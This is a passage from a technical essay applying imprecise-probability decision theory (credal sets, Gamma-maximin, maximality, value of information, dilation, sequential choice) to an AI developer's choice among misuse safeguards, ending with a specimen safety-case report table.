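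The guarantee also assumes that providers know how their own systems perform and decide whether to apply based on expected profit. A careless company, or one that would accept a loss to enter the market, might apply anyway. The scheme also relies on outputs, which can show how well a filter works but not how hard it would be to steal the model's weights. To assess protection against theft, a regulator would need to inspect the developer's security directly.

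## When to study further before choosing

The three remaining safeguards are hard to choose between only because p could lie anywhere from 0.28 to 0.70, so the developer could try to learn more about its attackers first. Whether that makes sense depends on how much a study could improve the choice and what could go wrong while the developer waits for the results.

### What a study would have to find

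A study can settle the choice without finding the exact value of p. Account monitoring has the highest expected net benefit at every p between 0.40 and two thirds, so if a study narrows the range to within those limits, maximality and E-admissibility both permit only monitoring. If the range were entirely below 0.40, both rules would permit only protection of model weights, and if it were between two thirds and 0.75, they would permit only the filter.

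Suppose investigators reopen the 19 unclear records of past attacks. Each record they trace to mostly untrained attackers raises the lower bound on p by 0.02, and each one traced to mostly skilled attackers lowers the upper bound by 0.02. If they found seven untrained cases and two skilled cases, the range would become 0.42 to 0.66 and only monitoring would remain, even if the other ten records stayed unclear. At least 16 of the 19 would have to be skilled cases to leave only protection of weights. No result could leave only the filter, since the range would be 0.66 to 0.70 even if all 19 were untrained cases.

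Before paying for the study, the developer should work out whether the result could change its choice, because a result that cannot is worth nothing to it. A developer that follows Levi and picks the E-admissible safeguard with the highest lower expectation already favours monitoring. Reopening the records could change that choice only if at least 14 of the 19 turned out to be skilled cases.

### The value of information under one distribution

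The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Under a single probability distribution, it is the expected net benefit of choosing after the information arrives, minus the expected net benefit of the best choice available now.

*Perfect information* would tell the developer who will attack in the coming year. If the attackers were mostly untrained, the developer would block whole subject areas, for a net benefit of 4.1. If they were mostly skilled, it would protect the weights, for a net benefit of 4. Before it hears the answer, its expected net benefit is therefore

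4.1p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 0.1p.

At p = 0.50 this is 4.05. The best choice without the information is monitoring, at 2.50, so perfect information is worth 1.55.

Maximality ruled out blocking whole subject areas, but the calculation includes that option again because learning who will attack moves p to 0 or 1, outside the original range. Blocking is the best safeguard at p = 1, so an analyst who left it out would slightly undervalue the information.

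### Two values for a credal set

A credal set contains more than one distribution, so this calculation no longer has a single answer. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) describes two ways to proceed. An analyst can calculate the ordinary value of information under each distribution in the set and report the range, or fix a decision rule, such as Gamma-maximin, and measure how much the information improves the result by that rule's standard.

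In the example, the ordinary value of perfect information at a given p is

(4 + 0.1p) − (highest expected net benefit of any safeguard at p).

Over the credal set, the value of perfect information ranges from 1.148 to 1.64. It is lowest at p = 0.28, peaks at p = 0.40, and falls to 1.27 at p = 0.70. An analyst who checked only the two ends of the set would have taken 1.27 as the maximum. Iskandar proves that the lowest value always occurs at a corner of the set, but the highest may lie inside it. Here the highest is at p = 0.40 because protection of weights and monitoring tie there, which makes choosing without the information hardest.

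Under Gamma-maximin, the developer's lower expectation with perfect information is 4 + 0.1 × 0.28 = 4.028. Without the information, the developer would choose screening of synthetic DNA orders, which has a lower expectation of 2.35. The information is therefore worth 4.028 − 2.35 = 1.678, more than its ordinary value at any p in the range.

This can happen because the two parts of the calculation can use different distributions. The ordinary calculation subtracts the value of the best safeguard at each p, which is always at least 2.40. Gamma-maximin subtracts only the 2.35 from screening, so some of the 1.678 is the benefit of no longer having to choose so cautiously. If the developer can split its budget, it can guarantee an expected 2.40 without any information, and the value of information falls to 4.028 − 2.40 = 1.628, which is inside the range. Iskandar proves that allowing mixtures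 always prevents the excess when the information is perfect. In Iskandar's most extreme example, one option gains 1 in the first state and loses 1 in the second, the other option does the reverse, and nothing is known about the states' probabilities. The ordinary value of information ranges from 0 to 1, while the Gamma-maximin value is 2, or 1 if mixtures are allowed.

### What the numbers mean for a funder

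Suppose a funder of safeguard research could pay for a study that would reveal who will attack. If the study cost 1 unit, it would be worth funding at every p in the range, so the funder would not need to choose a single value. If it cost 2 units, it would not be worth funding at any p. At 1.5 units, it would be worth funding only if p were between about 0.37 and 0.56. An analyst who used the midpoint, p = 0.49, would report that the study is worth 1.56 units and recommend it, without showing that the recommendation depended on p.

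The Gamma-maximin value, 1.678, measures what the study is worth to a developer who will use that rule. Such a developer would buy the study at a price of 1.65 units if it could not split its budget, although no single p in the range would justify that price. A funder should not treat 1.678 as the top of the range of values for the study, or apply it to developers who use a different rule. Iskandar recommends committing to the rule before anyone sees the results.

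Iskandar's worked example compares standard care with a drug that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Different sources for the drug's effect and for patients' risks give 12 distributions, and the credal set also includes their mixtures. Perfect information is worth about £329 per patient under the reference distribution. Across the set, that value ranges from £84 to £514, and the Gamma-maximin value is about £189. Which treatment is better also depends on the distribution. If research had to be worth £250 per patient to be funded, funding would be justified under the reference distribution but not under some of the others.

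Few studies reveal exactly what a decision-maker wants to know, so the table adds two weaker studies to the safeguards example. The first predicts who will attack and is right 80% of the time, whoever the attackers are. The second finds the exact value of p, as a perfect set of attack records might, but doesn't show who will attack this year. To value the second study, the analyst needs a distribution over the possible values of p, and the table allows any distribution over values between 0.28 and 0.70.

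| What the developer learns | Range of ordinary values | Value under Gamma-maximin | The same, if budgets can be split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will attack | 1.148 to 1.64 | 1.678 | 1.628 |
| A forecast that is right 80% of the time | 0.38 to 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| The exact value of p | 0 to 0.46 | 0.05 | 0 |

In the last row, a developer that uses Gamma-maximin and can split its budget places no value on learning p, because in the worst case p is 0.40, where no safeguard is worth more than the 2.40 the developer could already guarantee. A funder who pays for better attack records should therefore not expect the most cautious developers to value those records highly. The ordinary value of learning p is 0 if the analyst is already certain of p, and highest if p is probably 0.28 but might be 0.70.

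Neither the lowest nor the highest value of imperfect information has to occur at a corner of the credal set. Iskandar gives a case in which the value is zero at both ends of the set and about 0.36 in between, so the analyst also has to search inside the set.

Maximality and E-admissibility give no single value for further study, because they return a list of options rather than one choice. Perfect information raises the developer's expected net benefit by 1.27 to 2.91 if it would otherwise have funded the filter, by 1.15 to 2.87 if it would have funded protection of weights, and by 1.37 to 1.75 if it would have funded monitoring, depending on p. The analyst therefore also needs a rule for how the developer would choose from the list, both before and after the study. Iskandar does not develop one. The simplest would be whatever second criterion the developer has already written down.

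### How evidence can widen a range

So far, information has made the decision easier, but new evidence can also widen a range of probabilities. This is called *dilation* when it happens whatever the evidence turns out to be. In *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) investigated when dilation occurs.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin that has nothing to do with the attackers. An informant knows how the coin landed and whether the attackers are mostly untrained or mostly skilled. The informant will tell the developer only whether the two match, where heads matches untrained and tails matches skilled. Before the developer hears the answer, the probability of heads is 0.5 under every distribution in the credal set.

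For a given p, heads with untrained attackers has a probability of 0.5p, and tails with skilled attackers has a probability of 0.5(1 − p). The probability of a match is the sum of the two, which is always 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads after a match is therefore

0.5p / 0.5 = p,

and after a mismatch it is 1 − p. If the informant reports a match, the probability of heads goes from exactly 0.5 to a range from 0.28 to 0.70. If the informant reports a mismatch, the range is 0.30 to 0.72. The developer has learned nothing about the attackers, since the range for p is still 0.28 to 0.70 after either answer.

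The philosopher Roger White used a similar puzzle in 2010 to argue against sets of probabilities. According to the *reflection principle*, people should already hold any opinion they know they will hold once they are better informed. The developer knows that its range for heads will soon include everything from 0.30 to 0.70, so the principle seems to require that range now, even though the developer knows the coin is fair.

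The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that each distribution in the set satisfies the principle, because matches and mismatches are equally likely and the average of p and 1 − p is 0.5. Only the range as a whole appears to break it, and the range leaves out the developer's belief that high values for heads go with high values of p after a match and with low values of p after a mismatch. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, rejects the version of the principle that compares whole ranges, and shows that people with credal sets still defer to their better-informed selves under two weaker principles.

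Something like dilation can also arise without sets of probabilities. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern derive it from weak rules for non-numerical judgements such as "I am at least as confident of this as of that". Suppose someone is equally confident of heads and tails but has no view on whether untrained or skilled attackers are more likely. If they learn that the coin landed heads exactly when the attackers are untrained, they can no longer compare heads with tails without also comparing the attackers. It is therefore hard to blame the credal set for this result, since anyone who refuses to invent an opinion about the attackers faces it.

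Safety teams can face the same problem when they count flagged accounts. A fall in the number may be evidence that monitoring works well if the attackers are mostly untrained and have given up, or that it works poorly if they are mostly skilled and have learned to hide. If a rise is ambiguous in the opposite way, either result could widen the team's range for how well monitoring works. The remedy is to collect evidence about the attackers at the same time, because the range widens when the team doesn't know whether they are mostly untrained or mostly skilled.

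### Whether free evidence can be unwelcome

In 1967, I. J. Good proved that under a single distribution, free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Evidence is free if learning it uses no resources and does not change the options or what they are worth. After each possible result, the decision-maker can take the option that is best given that result. On average, this is worth at least as much as choosing any one option in advance, because that option is still available after every result. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, pointed out that dilation conflicts with this theorem.

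Suppose the developer can accept a bet that gains 2 units if the coin lands heads and loses 1 if it lands tails. At a probability of 0.5, the bet is worth 0.5. Its lower expectation is 0.28 × 2 − 0.72 × 1 = −0.16 after a match and −0.10 after a mismatch. Under Gamma-maximin, the developer would accept the bet now but decline it after either answer. A developer that foresees this will pay up to 0.5 units not to hear the answer.

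*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) uses a similar case with two urns. Together the urns hold ten black and ten white marbles, but nobody knows how the marbles are divided between them. Someone picks an urn by tossing a fair coin and draws a marble from it, and a bet gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The bet is worth exactly 1 before one learns which urn was picked, and anywhere from −1 to 3 afterwards. Someone who uses Gamma-maximin would pay almost 1 to avoid finding out.

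They explain the problem by imagining the credal set as a committee with one member for each distribution. In the coin example, a member who puts p at 0.28 would like to hear the answer, then bet after a mismatch and decline after a match, a plan worth 0.58. A member who puts p at 0.70 would also like to hear it, but would then do the reverse. Each would welcome the evidence if they could make the later choice alone, but they know the committee will make it and, under Gamma-maximin, will decline the bet either way.

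Maximality and E-admissibility do better, because they permit the developer to pay to avoid the evidence but never require it. After either answer, both rules permit the developer to accept or decline the bet, so it cannot predict what it will do. Some of its possible later choices do better than betting now and some do worse. Bradley and Steele prove that under maximality, learning free evidence is always permissible. They think this is the most one can ask of any rule for credal sets, and give up the stronger claim that paying to avoid free evidence is always irrational.

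Iskandar nonetheless proves that information never has negative value under Gamma-maximin if the decision-maker is free to ignore it. The two results are compatible because Iskandar compares whole plans before the evidence arrives. The plan "bet whatever the informant says" has a lower expectation of 0.5, the same as betting now. Bradley and Steele assume that the developer will apply the rule again after hearing the answer. A developer can get the benefit of Iskandar's result by deciding before a study which findings would change its choice, and keeping to its original choice otherwise. But this takes some resolve, since in the coin example the developer would have to accept a bet that it would decline if it applied Gamma-maximin again after hearing the answer.

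The freedom to ignore a study's result is essential. In Iskandar's example, a person can guarantee 0 by doing nothing, but if they have to respond differently to a study's two possible results, they can guarantee at most an expected −0.5. A regulator that required developers to change safeguards after every adverse test could create the same problem, which would give developers a reason not to test.

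Research on accuracy does not settle this dispute. Builes and colleagues object only to widening a belief without new evidence, which they call "dilating", so their argument does not apply to the coin example, where the informant's answer causes the widening. They allow people to narrow a range, so the developer could return to 0.5 after hearing the answer. But it could equally well move to 0.30, so permission to narrow does not settle whether the developer should bet.

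The dispute gives little reason to avoid most studies of safeguards. Knowing who will attack, or having a forecast that is right 80% of the time, greatly raises the developer's lower expectation. Problems arise when the meaning of a result depends on something else the developer knows little about, and an analyst can usually see this in advance.

### The cost of waiting

*The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends Good's theorem to uncertain evidence and examines whether such evidence is worth waiting for. The theorem assumes that waiting has no downside. But while a developer waits, its users and the public remain exposed to risk, and the developer should weigh that exposure as well as the price of the study.

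Suppose that net benefits build up evenly over the year and that the developer buys nothing until the study is finished. If the study takes a fraction t of the year and gives perfect information, the expected net benefit is (1 − t)(4 + 0.1p). Leaving aside the study's price, for every p in the range, studying first is better than choosing at once if the study takes less than about 15 weeks, and worse if it takes more than about 21 weeks. Between those limits, the better option depends on p.

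Weaker information justifies much shorter delays. The longest wait justified by the forecast that is right 80% of the time is between about six and 13 weeks, depending on p. Learning the exact value of p never justifies more than about eight weeks without protection. A developer that uses Gamma-maximin and cannot split its budget would wait only about a week to learn p.

The developer can avoid much of this loss by funding a safeguard while the study runs. Monitoring suits this because its expected net benefit is at least 2.28 at every p. If the developer pays for monitoring month by month and can switch safeguards without a penalty, perfect information is worth having at every p even if it takes about 34 weeks. This assumes that the new safeguard works immediately. If protecting the weights takes six months to set up, a finding in August that the attackers are mostly skilled will come too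 late to help that year.

Delay also makes findings less relevant, because developers keep releasing new models. The novice laboratory trial, for example, tested models that stronger ones have since replaced. Suppose there is a 30% chance that, before the study's results are available, a new model changes who attacks and makes the finding useless. If the developer would notice the change and ignore the finding, the value of perfect information falls by 30%, to between about 0.80 and 1.15.

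The loss can be greater if the developer does not notice that a study's findings are out of date. A study might correctly find that the attackers are mostly untrained, and the developer might respond by blocking whole subject areas. If a more capable model then attracts mostly skilled groups, the net benefit of blocking is −0.3, whereas monitoring would have given 2. So a study should record which model it applies to and what changes would make its findings out of date.

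It may also be better to study things that change more slowly than the models do. A filter's failure rate against one model may be of little use after the next release, while the way skilled groups choose their targets may stay the same for longer. If the study must be of the current model, a quick forecast that is right 80% of the time can be more useful than a perfect answer that arrives after the model has been replaced.

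## Making a series of choices without a sure loss

A developer chooses safeguards again with every model release, often with little new evidence about its attackers. Maximality and E-admissibility can permit each choice in a series even when another series the developer could have chosen would have left it better off at every p in the range.

### Switching and switching back

Suppose the developer has ordered the content filter for its next model, but before the release it cancels the order and chooses protection of model weights instead. Both rules permit this, because protection of weights is the best of the six safeguards when p is below 0.40. A few weeks later the developer returns to the filter. Changing at this stage reduces the value of the new choice by 0.1 units, so the filter is now worth 3.9 against untrained users and −0.1 against skilled groups. At p = 0.70 it still beats protection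 of weights by 2.70 to 1.20, so both rules permit this change too. The developer ends up with the filter it first ordered, but is 0.1 units worse off whoever attacks.

If the developer had used protection of weights for a while before switching back, the loss would not be certain, because that safeguard might have done better than the filter in the meantime. Frequent switching can still be wasteful. Suppose the developer alternates between the filter and protection of weights over four releases, each with the same p and a full year of benefits. Even if switching costs nothing, the four years are worth 4p + (4 − 4p) + 4p + (4 − 4p) = 8 units. Account monitoring for all four releases would be worth 8 + 4p units, which is between 1.12 and 2.80 units more. The alternating series is therefore not E-admissible, even though each choice in it is. If p changes between releases, the developer may have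 good reason to change safeguards.

### Refusing two measures that pay off together

A developer can also lose by refusing too much, as a version of Elga's two bets shows. Imagine two large measures that come up for approval one after the other and cost 10 units each. Measure A prevents 25 units of harm if the attackers are mostly skilled, Measure B prevents 25 units if they are mostly untrained, and each prevents none otherwise.

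| Decision | Net benefit, untrained | Net benefit, skilled | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept A only | −10 | 15 | −2.5 | 8 |
| Accept B only | 15 | −10 | −3 | 7.5 |
| Accept both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Measure A has an expected net benefit of 15 − 25p, which is negative when p is above 0.60. Measure B's is 25p − 10, which is negative when p is below 0.40. The range from 0.28 to 0.70 includes values of p that make each measure's expected net benefit negative, so a developer that considers each measure separately may refuse both. It then gets nothing, although accepting both would have given it 5 units whoever attacked. A developer with a single value of p would accept at least one measure, because every p is either below 0.60 or above 0.40.

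In Elga's original example, a person is offered two bets, in dollars, on a statement such as "it will rain tomorrow", whose probability they place only between 10% and 80%. The person cares only about money, knows that both bets are coming and learns nothing relevant between them. Elga claims that a perfectly rational person would accept at least one bet, and argues that no acceptable rule for sets of probabilities guarantees this. He concludes that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities. This conclusion still allows two analysts with the same records to reasonably hold different probabilities, such as 0.45 and 0.55.

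Elga admits he has no further argument that refusing both bets is irrational, and only asks readers to imagine someone doing it. According to Elga, Levi accepts that a person may refuse both, since they need not judge both bets by the same distribution. Levi's view is consistent, but a developer that adopts it has to explain to its board why it passed up a sure gain of 5 units.

A developer could avoid the problem by using the midpoint of its range for every decision. At p = 0.49, measure A is worth 2.75 and measure B is worth 2.25, so the developer would accept both. But under this rule, a ticket that pays 100 units if the attackers are mostly untrained must be worth exactly 49 units to the developer. Elga objects that evidence too thin for an exact probability is also too thin for an exact price. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, adds the philosopher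 Sarah Moss's result that people who use midpoints do not always bet like someone with exact probabilities.

### Letting earlier choices constrain later ones

Elga considers three ways in which refusing the first bet might affect the second, and rejects them all.

One option is to narrow the range to fit the choice just made. Refusing measure A makes sense only if p is at least 0.60, so the developer would use a range from 0.60 to 0.70 from then on. Measure B is worth at least 5 units across that range. But the developer would then be changing a belief without evidence. Elga compares this to someone who puts on a rain poncho and thereby becomes confident that it will rain. An auditor would find nothing in the attack records to support the narrower range.

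The developer could instead keep its beliefs unchanged and make a plan to accept B if it refuses A. Elga compares someone who has refused the first bet with someone who was never offered it. Both have the same beliefs, care only about money, and face the same consequences from the second bet, so rationality cannot require one to accept it and allow the other to refuse. Elga thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. Defenders of resolute choice reply that people who keep their plans do better by their own standards. Companies also have suppliers and staff who rely on their plans, and a company usually pays something to abandon a plan. Elga's example deliberately excludes such reasons for keeping one.

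On the third proposal, which Elga adapts from the philosophers Caspar Hare and Brian Weatherson, a person may refuse either bet but not both. Elga objects that refusing the second bet would then be unacceptable for someone who had refused the first but not for someone who had never been offered it, even though they face the same choice. Supporters also have to decide which choices form a series, since a company makes thousands and cannot judge them all together. In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) suggests that they could count only choices that a person expects to make together or sees as parts of one larger action.

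For a developer, planning seems the best of these replies. The developer doesn't have to change what it reports about its attackers, and it can consider the two measures together. Refusing both is then one of the options, and maximality rules it out because accepting both is better at every p. Planning works only for choices the developer can foresee.

### Predicting one's own next choice

Some critics think Elga overlooked what a person can achieve by looking ahead. Taken separately, measures A and B both have negative lower expectations, so a developer using Gamma-maximin would refuse each of them. But suppose the developer knows it will use Gamma-maximin for both decisions. If it accepts A, it will also accept B, because that raises its lower expectation from −2.5 to 5. If it refuses A, it will also refuse B, because B alone has a lower expectation of −3. Its first decision is therefore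 between a lower expectation of 5 and one of 0, so it accepts both measures.

Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* proves that this works for any range, as long as the person remembers the first choice, knows their own probabilities and is sure that they will choose rationally later. Sahlin and Weirich's *Unsharp sharpness* also defends Gamma-maximin against Elga, who concedes the point in the errata.

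Chandler shows that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance don't give the same protection. These rules can permit either decision about measure B, so the developer may think it equally likely to accept or refuse B, whatever it does about A. Accepting A then changes the developer's total by 15 − 25p, which is −2.5 at p = 0.70, so it may refuse A. When B comes up, p might be 0.28, so it may refuse B too. Chandler adds that this doesn't break the usual rule against choosing an option that is worse in every state, because the person never chooses directly between both bets and neither.

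Mahtani disputes the assumption that people can predict their own choices. Someone with a wide range of probabilities may accept a bet and then refuse it five minutes later with no new evidence, much as someone guessing whether a jar holds at least 150 sweets might give either answer. If so, they cannot work out at the first bet what they will do at the second. This is a strong objection to the reply as a description of how people choose, but it is weaker against a company with a written policy of using Gamma-maximin, because anyone can calculate what the policy will select next. If the board often overrides the policy, however, the company's choices are as unpredictable as the bettor's.

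### Paying to have one's hands tied

Gamma-maximin also causes problems in a series of choices. It can make people pay to avoid information, and it can make them pay for a commitment that they could carry out for free. *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees* (Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos, 2005) works through Seidenfeld's example, which uses a fair coin and an event whose probability is between 0.25 and 0.75. For 0.40, a person can buy a bet that pays 1 if the coin lands heads and the event happens, or if the coin lands tails and the event doesn't. The bet has an expected value of 0.50 before subtracting the price and 0.10 after.

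The person can pay 0.35 to see the coin first and then choose between a certain 0.40, a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't. They could reproduce the first bet by betting on the event after heads and against it after tails, for a net expected value of 0.15. But once they see the coin, each bet has a lower expectation of 0.25, so Gamma-maximin selects the certain 0.40, which leaves 0.05 after the 0.35 charge. A person who foresees this choice will buy the more expensive bet.

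The six safeguards produce a similar *decision tree*, a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur. Suppose the developer can fund only one safeguard, but a ticket drawn at random may determine which. The figures are lower expectations.

- Fund screening of synthetic DNA orders now: 2.35.
- Pay an outside firm 0.03 units to draw the ticket and install whatever it names, with a 20% chance of protection of weights and an 80% chance of monitoring: 2.40 − 0.03 = 2.37.
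- Draw the same ticket for free, then choose any safeguard:
  - install whatever the ticket names: 2.40 as a plan made before the draw;
  - apply Gamma-maximin after the draw, which selects screening whatever the ticket names: 2.35.

A developer that expects to apply Gamma-maximin again after the draw will pay the firm, even though it would do 0.03 units better at every p by drawing the ticket and obeying it without the firm. Before the draw, the two safeguards hedge each other. Once one of them has been drawn, that hedge is gone and screening looks safer. A developer that could trust itself to obey the ticket would not need the firm, so supporters of Gamma-maximin who want to avoid the fee also have to defend resolute choice.

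### Working backwards through a decision tree

An analyst can compare all complete plans at the start, or work backwards, deciding the last choices first and dropping whatever the rule rejects there. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, illustrate why the method matters with a rule that reweights probabilities. In their example, one plan is worth about 1,125 at the start, a second 1,000 and a third 924. The first and third begin with the same step, but after taking it the person prefers to continue with the third. A *resolute* person carries out the first plan anyway. A *sophisticated* person foresees the change of preference and chooses the second. A *myopic* person starts the first plan and then switches to the third, which had the lowest value at the start.

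Comparing every plan quickly becomes impractical. A developer might choose among six safeguards at each of three releases, with a study that has two possible results after each of the first two. It would then face one decision at the first release, two possible decisions at the second and four at the third, which makes 6⁷ = 279,936 plans. Dropping three safeguards at each of the four possible third-release decisions would leave 17,496.

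In *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions*, Huntley and Troffaes (2011) prove that working backwards gives the right list of plans under maximality and E-admissibility. In their example, a walker can buy a weather forecast for 0.5 units before deciding whether to take a waterproof, and the walker's probabilities allow a 10% chance that the usual weather model is wrong. Four of the six possible plans involve buying the forecast. Under maximality, the walker should take the waterproof if the forecast is for rain and leave it at home otherwise, so the first step rules out the other three of those four plans. The walker then compares the remaining one with the two plans that don't involve buying the forecast, and finds that buying the forecast and following it is best.

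Working backwards can fail under Gamma-maximin, the best-case rule, Hurwicz weights and interval dominance, because a safeguard that the rule rejects at a later step may belong to a plan that it accepts at the start. Suppose there is an even chance that a regulator will impose the filter, and otherwise the developer may choose freely. In the free choice, interval dominance rejects identity checks. But the whole plan "identity checks unless the regulator imposes the filter" is worth 1.5 + 0.75p, or up to 2.025. This exceeds the highest lower expectation of any plan, which is 2.00 for protection of weights, so interval dominance keeps the plan with identity checks. Maximality rejects identity checks both in the free choice and as part of the whole plan. Huntley and Troffaes show that working backwards with interval dominance never loses a plan that maximality would keep, so an analyst can use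 it as a quick first screen.

Even under maximality and E-admissibility, a developer cannot apply the rule afresh at each step and forget the plan. Huntley and Troffaes (2012), in *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees*, note that both rules can permit a step on its own that they reject as part of a whole plan, though never the reverse. In the free ticket example, maximality permits screening after the draw, but before the draw it rejects the plan of funding screening whatever the ticket names, because following the ticket is worth 0.05 more at every p. Almost no rule except maximising expected value under one distribution avoids such conflicts in every tree, and even that rule can fail when an event has probability zero.

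These results favour maximality and E-admissibility for planning several releases, provided the developer chooses one plan from the final list and keeps to it until it learns something the plan did not anticipate. Kikuti and colleagues prefer to decide step by step, because a large tree has too many plans to compare. But with maximality or E-admissibility, a developer can save work by working backwards through the tree and still commit to a whole plan at the end.

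### When the data make a fixed rule look wrong

Committing to a plan is harder to defend when the plan looks foolish in light of the data. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* gives an example for minimax regret, in a trial that assigns people to an old or a new treatment by coin toss. One rule that minimises the largest regret for this design scores each treatment by its successes minus half its cases. If the old treatment succeeds in 550 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 99 of 100, the scores are 50 and 49. The rule therefore selects the old treatment, although it succeeded 55% of the time and the new one 99%.

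To justify that choice after seeing the data, one would have to be sure that the true success rates differ by only about 2.3 percentage points. The observed difference is 44 points, with a standard error of less than 2. The example is extreme, because a fair coin would almost never divide 1,100 people so unevenly. But in simulations with 1,000 people, the rule sometimes selected the old treatment when a standard test favoured the new one, particularly when success rates were close to 0 or 1, as they often are in tests of good safeguards.

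The paper proposes rules that avoid such reversals. The decision-maker works out the worst case separately after each possible result, using whatever range they would then accept, and averages these worst cases, weighting each by the probability of its result. The plan that is best at the start then remains best after the data arrive. This requires exact probabilities for the results, though not for the underlying facts. The paper argues that an experienced researcher may well have a good idea of what studies tend to find. The developer in the example lacks this knowledge, because a forecast that is right 80% of the time will predict untrained attackers with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, which could be anything from about 0.37 to 0.62.

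Consistency also doesn't prevent every sure loss. The ticket has exact probabilities, so the developer could apply the new rule to it. It would value obeying the ticket at 0.2 × 1.20 + 0.8 × 2.28, or about 2.06, and would therefore fund screening without paying the outside firm. It would never want to change its mind, but it would still give up the 0.05 units that obeying the ticket would gain it at every p.

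### Records, packages and a required gain

A developer can prevent most of these losses with ordinary record-keeping. For every decision, including refusals, it should write down the options, the range for p, the rule it applied and the reason for the choice. Such a record could show that the developer refused measure A for fear that the attackers were mostly untrained, then refused measure B for fear that they were mostly skilled. It could also show that the developer had good reason to refuse both. For example, if new evidence after the first refusal had narrowed the range to between 0.28 and 0.38, measure B would have been worth at most −0.5.

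The developer should also evaluate measures as packages when they are due in the same planning period and depend on the same unknown. Six yes-or-no measures make 64 packages, but twenty make more than a million, so the analyst has to group them. The list of packages should include refusing everything, and the payoffs should account for overlap between measures. If A and B duplicated more than 5 units of each other's benefit regardless of who attacked, accepting both would be worse than refusing both. When an unforeseen measure comes up, the developer should check the record for related measures it refused earlier and find out whether they are still available.

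Before switching safeguards, the developer should state what it expects to gain after paying for the switch. The strictest requirement is that the new safeguard be better at every p in the range. If new evidence only narrows the range, a developer that follows this requirement will end up with a safeguard that is better than its original one at every remaining p, however many times it switches. But the requirement can also prevent the developer from replacing a poor choice. A developer that already has the filter could never replace it with monitoring, because the filter is slightly better when p is above two thirds.

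A more flexible requirement is that every switch raise a fixed score, such as the lower expectation, by more than the loss from switching. If that loss is 0.1 units, the developer can move from the filter to monitoring, which raises the lower expectation by 1.16, but not from the filter to protection of weights, which raises it by only 0.08. While the range stays the same, no series of switches can lead back to a worse version of the original safeguard, because that version would have a lower score. However, the developer must use the same score for every release. If it switched from monitoring to protection of weights for the higher upper expectation, and then back for the higher lower expectation, it would lose 0.2 units and have the same safeguard as before.

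## How to report and check a finding of incomparability

A developer may have to defend its choice of safeguard in a risk report or in a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The board reading it needs to know what to fund and why, and the auditor needs enough detail to repeat the analysis and get the same answer. Writing only "The safeguards were incomparable, so we chose monitoring" doesn't give either of them enough information.

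A finding of incomparability concerns which safeguard to add next, while the main claim of a safety case is that the remaining risk is acceptable. All six safeguards in the example might leave the risk too high, so the developer has to argue for that claim separately.

### What the report must contain

- The states, and the net benefit of every safeguard in each state, with the source of each number. The list should include buying nothing and any option that the developer considered and dropped.
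- The credal set, with separate evidence for each bound, because a reader may accept one bound and doubt the other.
- The decision rule and any second criterion, with proof that the developer fixed them before it saw the results.
- The pairwise results, which compare each two safeguards at the same value of p. Separate ranges of expected net benefit would not let an auditor check maximality.
- The safeguards ruled out, and what beats each of them.
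- How the developer made the final choice, and who made it.
- The finding that would change the choice, described so that an investigator could look for it.

If anyone on the team has a best guess for p, the drafter should add it and label it as a guess. Here is an example for the six safeguards, using the same illustrative numbers as before.

| Item | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which one of six safeguards to fund for the coming year. Each costs 1 unit. Buying nothing has a net benefit of 0. |
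| States | The year's serious attackers are mostly untrained (probability p) or mostly skilled (1 − p). We assume that our choice does not change p. |
| Net benefit (untrained, skilled) | Filter 4, 0. Protection of weights 0, 4. Account monitoring 3, 2. Identity checks 0.5, 3. Screening of DNA orders 2.35, 2.35. Blocking subject areas 4.1, −0.3. |
| Credal set | p is between 0.28 and 0.70. |
| Lower bound | Attackers were mostly untrained in 14 of 48 past cases and unclear in 19. The imprecise Dirichlet model adds 2 imaginary cases, for a total of 50. Counting the unclear and imaginary cases as mostly skilled gives 14/50 = 0.28. |
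| Upper bound | Attackers were mostly skilled in 15 of the 48. Counting the 19 unclear and 2 imaginary cases as mostly untrained gives 1 − 15/50 = 0.70. |
| Rule | Maximality, then E-admissibility, then the highest lower expectation. We gave the auditor this rule before we calculated any expected net benefit. |
| Ruled out by maximality | Identity checks (screening is better by at least 0.05) and blocking (the filter is better by at least 0.02). |
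| Ruled out by E-admissibility | Screening. Some other safeguard is always worth at least 0.05 more, but which one depends on p. |
| Remaining safeguards | Filter, protection of weights and monitoring. Each two of them are incomparable. |
| Choice | The board chose monitoring because its lower expectation is 2.28, against 1.20 for protection of weights and 1.12 for the filter. This reflects caution. We have not found that monitoring is best at every p. |
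| What would change it | Tracing at least 14 of the 19 unclear cases to mostly skilled attackers, with the rest still unclear, would lead us to protect the weights. Raising the estimate for screening to 2.40 would lead us to choose screening. |

The pairwise results go in a second table. A positive number means that the first safeguard in the pair is ahead.

| Pair | Lead at p = 0.28 | Lead at p = 0.70 | Order reverses at |
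|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, weights | −1.76 | 1.60 | 0.50 |
| Filter, monitoring | −1.16 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Filter, identity checks | −1.18 | 1.55 | 0.46 |
| Filter, screening | −1.23 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Filter, blocking | 0.19 | 0.02 | never |
| Weights, monitoring | 0.60 | −1.50 | 0.40 |
| Weights, identity checks | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.67 |
| Weights, screening | 0.53 | −1.15 | 0.41 |
| Weights, blocking | 1.95 | −1.58 | 0.51 |
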